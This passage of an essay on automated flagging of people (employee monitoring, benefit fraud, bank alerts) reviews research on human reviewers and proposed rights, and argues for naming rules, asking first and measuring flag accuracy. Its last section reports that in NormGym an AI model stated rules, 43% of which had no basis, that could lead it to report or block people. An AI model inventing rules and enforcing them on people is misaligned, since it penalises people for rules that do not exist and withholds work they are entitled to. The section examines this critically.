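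Reviewers do not always trust a computer more than they trust a colleague. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) report three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment whose participants were not civil servants, people were readier to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, but the civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert. If so, that alertness may fade as people forget the scandal.

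The best evidence that reviewers can correct errors comes from a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault made some of the risk scores shown to staff for reported families wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had not been told about the fault, but they could form their own view from the caller's account and the family's records. A reviewer who sees only "risk: high" and a z-score has no such information to check the score against.

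None of these studies tested reviewers who judged people against their own past, but they suggest that a reviewer of the 200 downloads should see the project plan and be able to call the manager. It would also help to hide the score until the reviewer has reached a view, as Britain's benefits department does when caseworkers check requests for advances. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them. Green proposes requiring agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

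### Three proposed rights

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argue that data protection law gives people too little control over what organizations conclude from their data. Under their proposal, an organization that draws a high-risk inference about someone would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. That person could then challenge the inference if it was unreasonable.

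Requiring reliable inferences would rule out much of what monitoring systems now support. If about 8% of flagged employees are thieves, an employer can reasonably infer that a flagged employee might be a thief and is worth a phone call, but not that the employee is a thief. However, this requirement doesn't protect an employee who is punished for the departure from habit itself, because software can establish with near certainty that the departure happened. Only a requirement of relevance helps in that case, because the employer has to explain why the habit matters.

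Because even an accurate rule fits some people badly, Cen and Raghavan argue in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) that a decision-maker should not presume that a rule suits the person being judged. The decision-maker should first take care to rule out that the person is an exception, and take more care when the possible harm is greater. They ask decision-makers to consider how far the rule reflects the individual, how uncertain the result is and how much harm a mistake would do.

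Their proposal fits cases like the SNAP grocer who sells bulk packs of meat, but it fits baselines built from a person's own past less well. Such a baseline is already as individual as a rule can be, and it still fails because the log leaves out the manager's approval. The right also assumes a legitimate rule to which someone can be an exception. Nobody had good reason to make a rule against departing from habit, so an employee who breaks it needs to challenge the rule itself, not claim an exception to it.

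In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Kaminski and Urban propose an individual right to challenge decisions made by AI, modeled on due process. They compare existing ways of contesting decisions, which differ in whether they set out precise steps or broad standards, and in whether they give people substantive rights as well as procedural ones. The second difference matters most for baselines. If an employee flagged for downloading 200 files has only a procedural right, they get a hearing and lose once the company shows that they downloaded the files. To have any chance, they need a substantive standard, such as a requirement that the company show a breach of its data policy. Contesting also takes time and confidence, so a right that people have to invoke is least helpful to those who lack either.

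### Name the rule and ask first

An organization should have to name the rule it thinks someone has broken before it penalizes them. This would fill the gap in all three proposals, because the person would have something to argue about other than their own habits. An organization that cannot name a rule can still ask questions, and it can write a new rule that applies from then on.

The company should usually ask the employee before restricting access, because one answer often settles the matter. A short hold makes sense when waiting could cause large losses. In the earlier example of 109 flagged employees, nine of them thieves, suppose an hour without access costs $60 in lost work for each honest person. Holding everyone for an hour then costs $6,000, which is worthwhile if each thief would otherwise do more than about $670 of damage in that hour. Theft of customer records easily exceeds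 that. A second hour costs another $6,000 and is worthwhile only if the company still does not know why the files moved. A hold should therefore end automatically unless somebody renews it and records the reason. It can also block only large transfers and leave email working.

### Leave the burden of proof with the accuser

A flag raises the odds of guilt, but seldom enough to justify a penalty. If 9 of 109 flagged people are thieves, the odds that a flagged person is guilty are 9 to 100. To make theft more likely than not, the company needs further evidence that is just over 11 times as likely if the person is a thief as if they are honest. To be 95% sure of theft, it needs evidence that is about 210 times as likely.

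Failing to reply to a letter is not enough evidence to count a departure from habit against someone. Suppose 60% of thieves and 30% of honest people fail to answer in time. Silence then doubles the odds of guilt, which raises the probability from 8% to about 15%. An agency that treats silence as proof, as Robodebt in effect did, would penalize mostly honest people. A false explanation is much better evidence, since few honest employees would falsely claim a manager's approval.

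The person may still have to answer reasonable questions, because they often know things nobody else does. But the organization should check what it can find for itself, such as the migration plan on its own servers.

### Let baselines expire

A baseline should lapse when a change such as a promotion, a new child, an illness or a move makes it out of date. Employers already record promotions and leave, so they can reset the baseline without asking the employee to prove anything. Banks know less about their customers' lives, but they can let a customer report a house purchase once and take it into account in later alerts.

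Resetting a baseline leaves a period in which the software cannot detect unusual behavior, and a thief could claim a change of circumstances to get a reset. During that period, the company can rely on its written rules and on comparisons with peers. It can also require a record of the change, not just the employee's word, before it resets the baseline. It should keep expired baselines out of disciplinary files, where someone might later read "four times the usual activity" without knowing that the person had changed jobs.

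### Count the flags that prove right

An organization that acts on flags should know how many are correct, and it can't learn this from its reviewers' decisions alone. Suppose reviewers of the 109 flagged employees confirm the flags on all nine thieves, but also on 40 of the 100 honest people. The organization would record 49 of the 109 flags, or 45%, as correct, when only 8% were. Reviewers who follow the score make the software seem more accurate than it is, which encourages them to follow it more.

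A better measurement has a second reviewer, who has not seen the score, check a sample of cases against the named rule. Including some people the software did not flag shows how much it improves on random selection and how much wrongdoing it misses. Small samples give imprecise estimates. If 2 of 30 checked flags prove right, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 22%. A small firm may never collect enough cases to justify an automatic penalty, which is a good reason not to have one. Organizations should also publish the figures separately for each type of baseline, since good results from matching stolen passwords are not evidence that comparing people with their own past behavior works.

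### Cost, delay and tipping off

These requirements cost money. If software raises 100 false flags a day in a company of 10,000, and each takes 15 minutes to check, the company needs about three full-time reviewers, which seems affordable for an employer of that size. Manual review is harder for a bank. The retuned Spanish system flagged 133,254 legitimate purchases in a test, and checking them at 15 minutes each would have taken more than 33,000 hours. An automated text message is the only practical way to ask about a card payment, and it is good enough because the customer can usually release the payment within a minute. Cost justifies cheap checks for small restrictions, but it is a much weaker reason to rely on them for account closures or fraud penalties, which are rarer and do far more damage.

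Delay matters most when the harm is fast and hard to reverse, as when a thief is emptying an account or malware is spreading through a network. In those cases, it is right to stop the activity immediately, even on weak evidence. A two-year-old benefit debt or a slow week in a warehouse does not require such a fast response.

The most serious objection to asking questions is that it warns the guilty. An insider who hears about an alert can delete files, and US banks must keep suspicious activity reports secret for a similar reason. But a sudden penalty also warns the guilty. The need for secrecy is a good reason to watch quietly and delay the questions, but it supports an unexplained restriction only for as long as the organization needs to secure money or evidence. If the organization must withhold its reasons from the person for longer, somebody independent should see them, as the Court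 of Justice of the EU requires when a company claims a trade secret.

Publishing the threshold could also help thieves, because an employee who knows that copying 32 files a day will not trigger an alert can steal 32 a day. Naming the rule carries less risk, because "do not take customer data that your work does not require" gives a thief no number to stay under. If an explanation given to one employee reveals the threshold, the company should change the threshold afterward or rely on more than one signal.

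### Agents that act on inferred rules

The requirements matter when an AI agent uses a rule it inferred from people's behavior to report people, block their requests or refuse to act for them. It shouldn't need proof to follow a rule that restricts only the agent itself. A mail robot that needlessly avoids a corridor, for example, wastes only a few minutes.

Naming the rule matters even more for an agent than for an employer, because the agent's rule may be imaginary. In NormGym, 43% of the rules that Claude Opus 5 stated had no basis in the norm or the instructions. If people broke all of the model's rules equally often, 43 of every 100 reports it made would concern rules that do not exist, even if it observed every act correctly. An agent should record where each rule came from: a written policy, an objection it witnessed, or only the fact that people usually behave that way. The last of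 these may justify asking a question, but not reporting wrongdoing.

Asking the person first applies almost unchanged to agents, and it is easier for an agent than for a bank because the agent is often already talking to the person. The burden of proof is greater, because somebody has to establish that the rule exists as well as that the person broke it. An employer who disciplines staff whenever an agent reports them has skipped both steps, and in Europe the report itself might count as a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

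Expiry needs more care, because software that deletes rules nobody has recently been sanctioned for breaking could delete the ones everyone obeys. An agent should ask a responsible person to confirm an old rule instead of dropping it. Until someone answers, the agent can keep following the rule without enforcing it on others.
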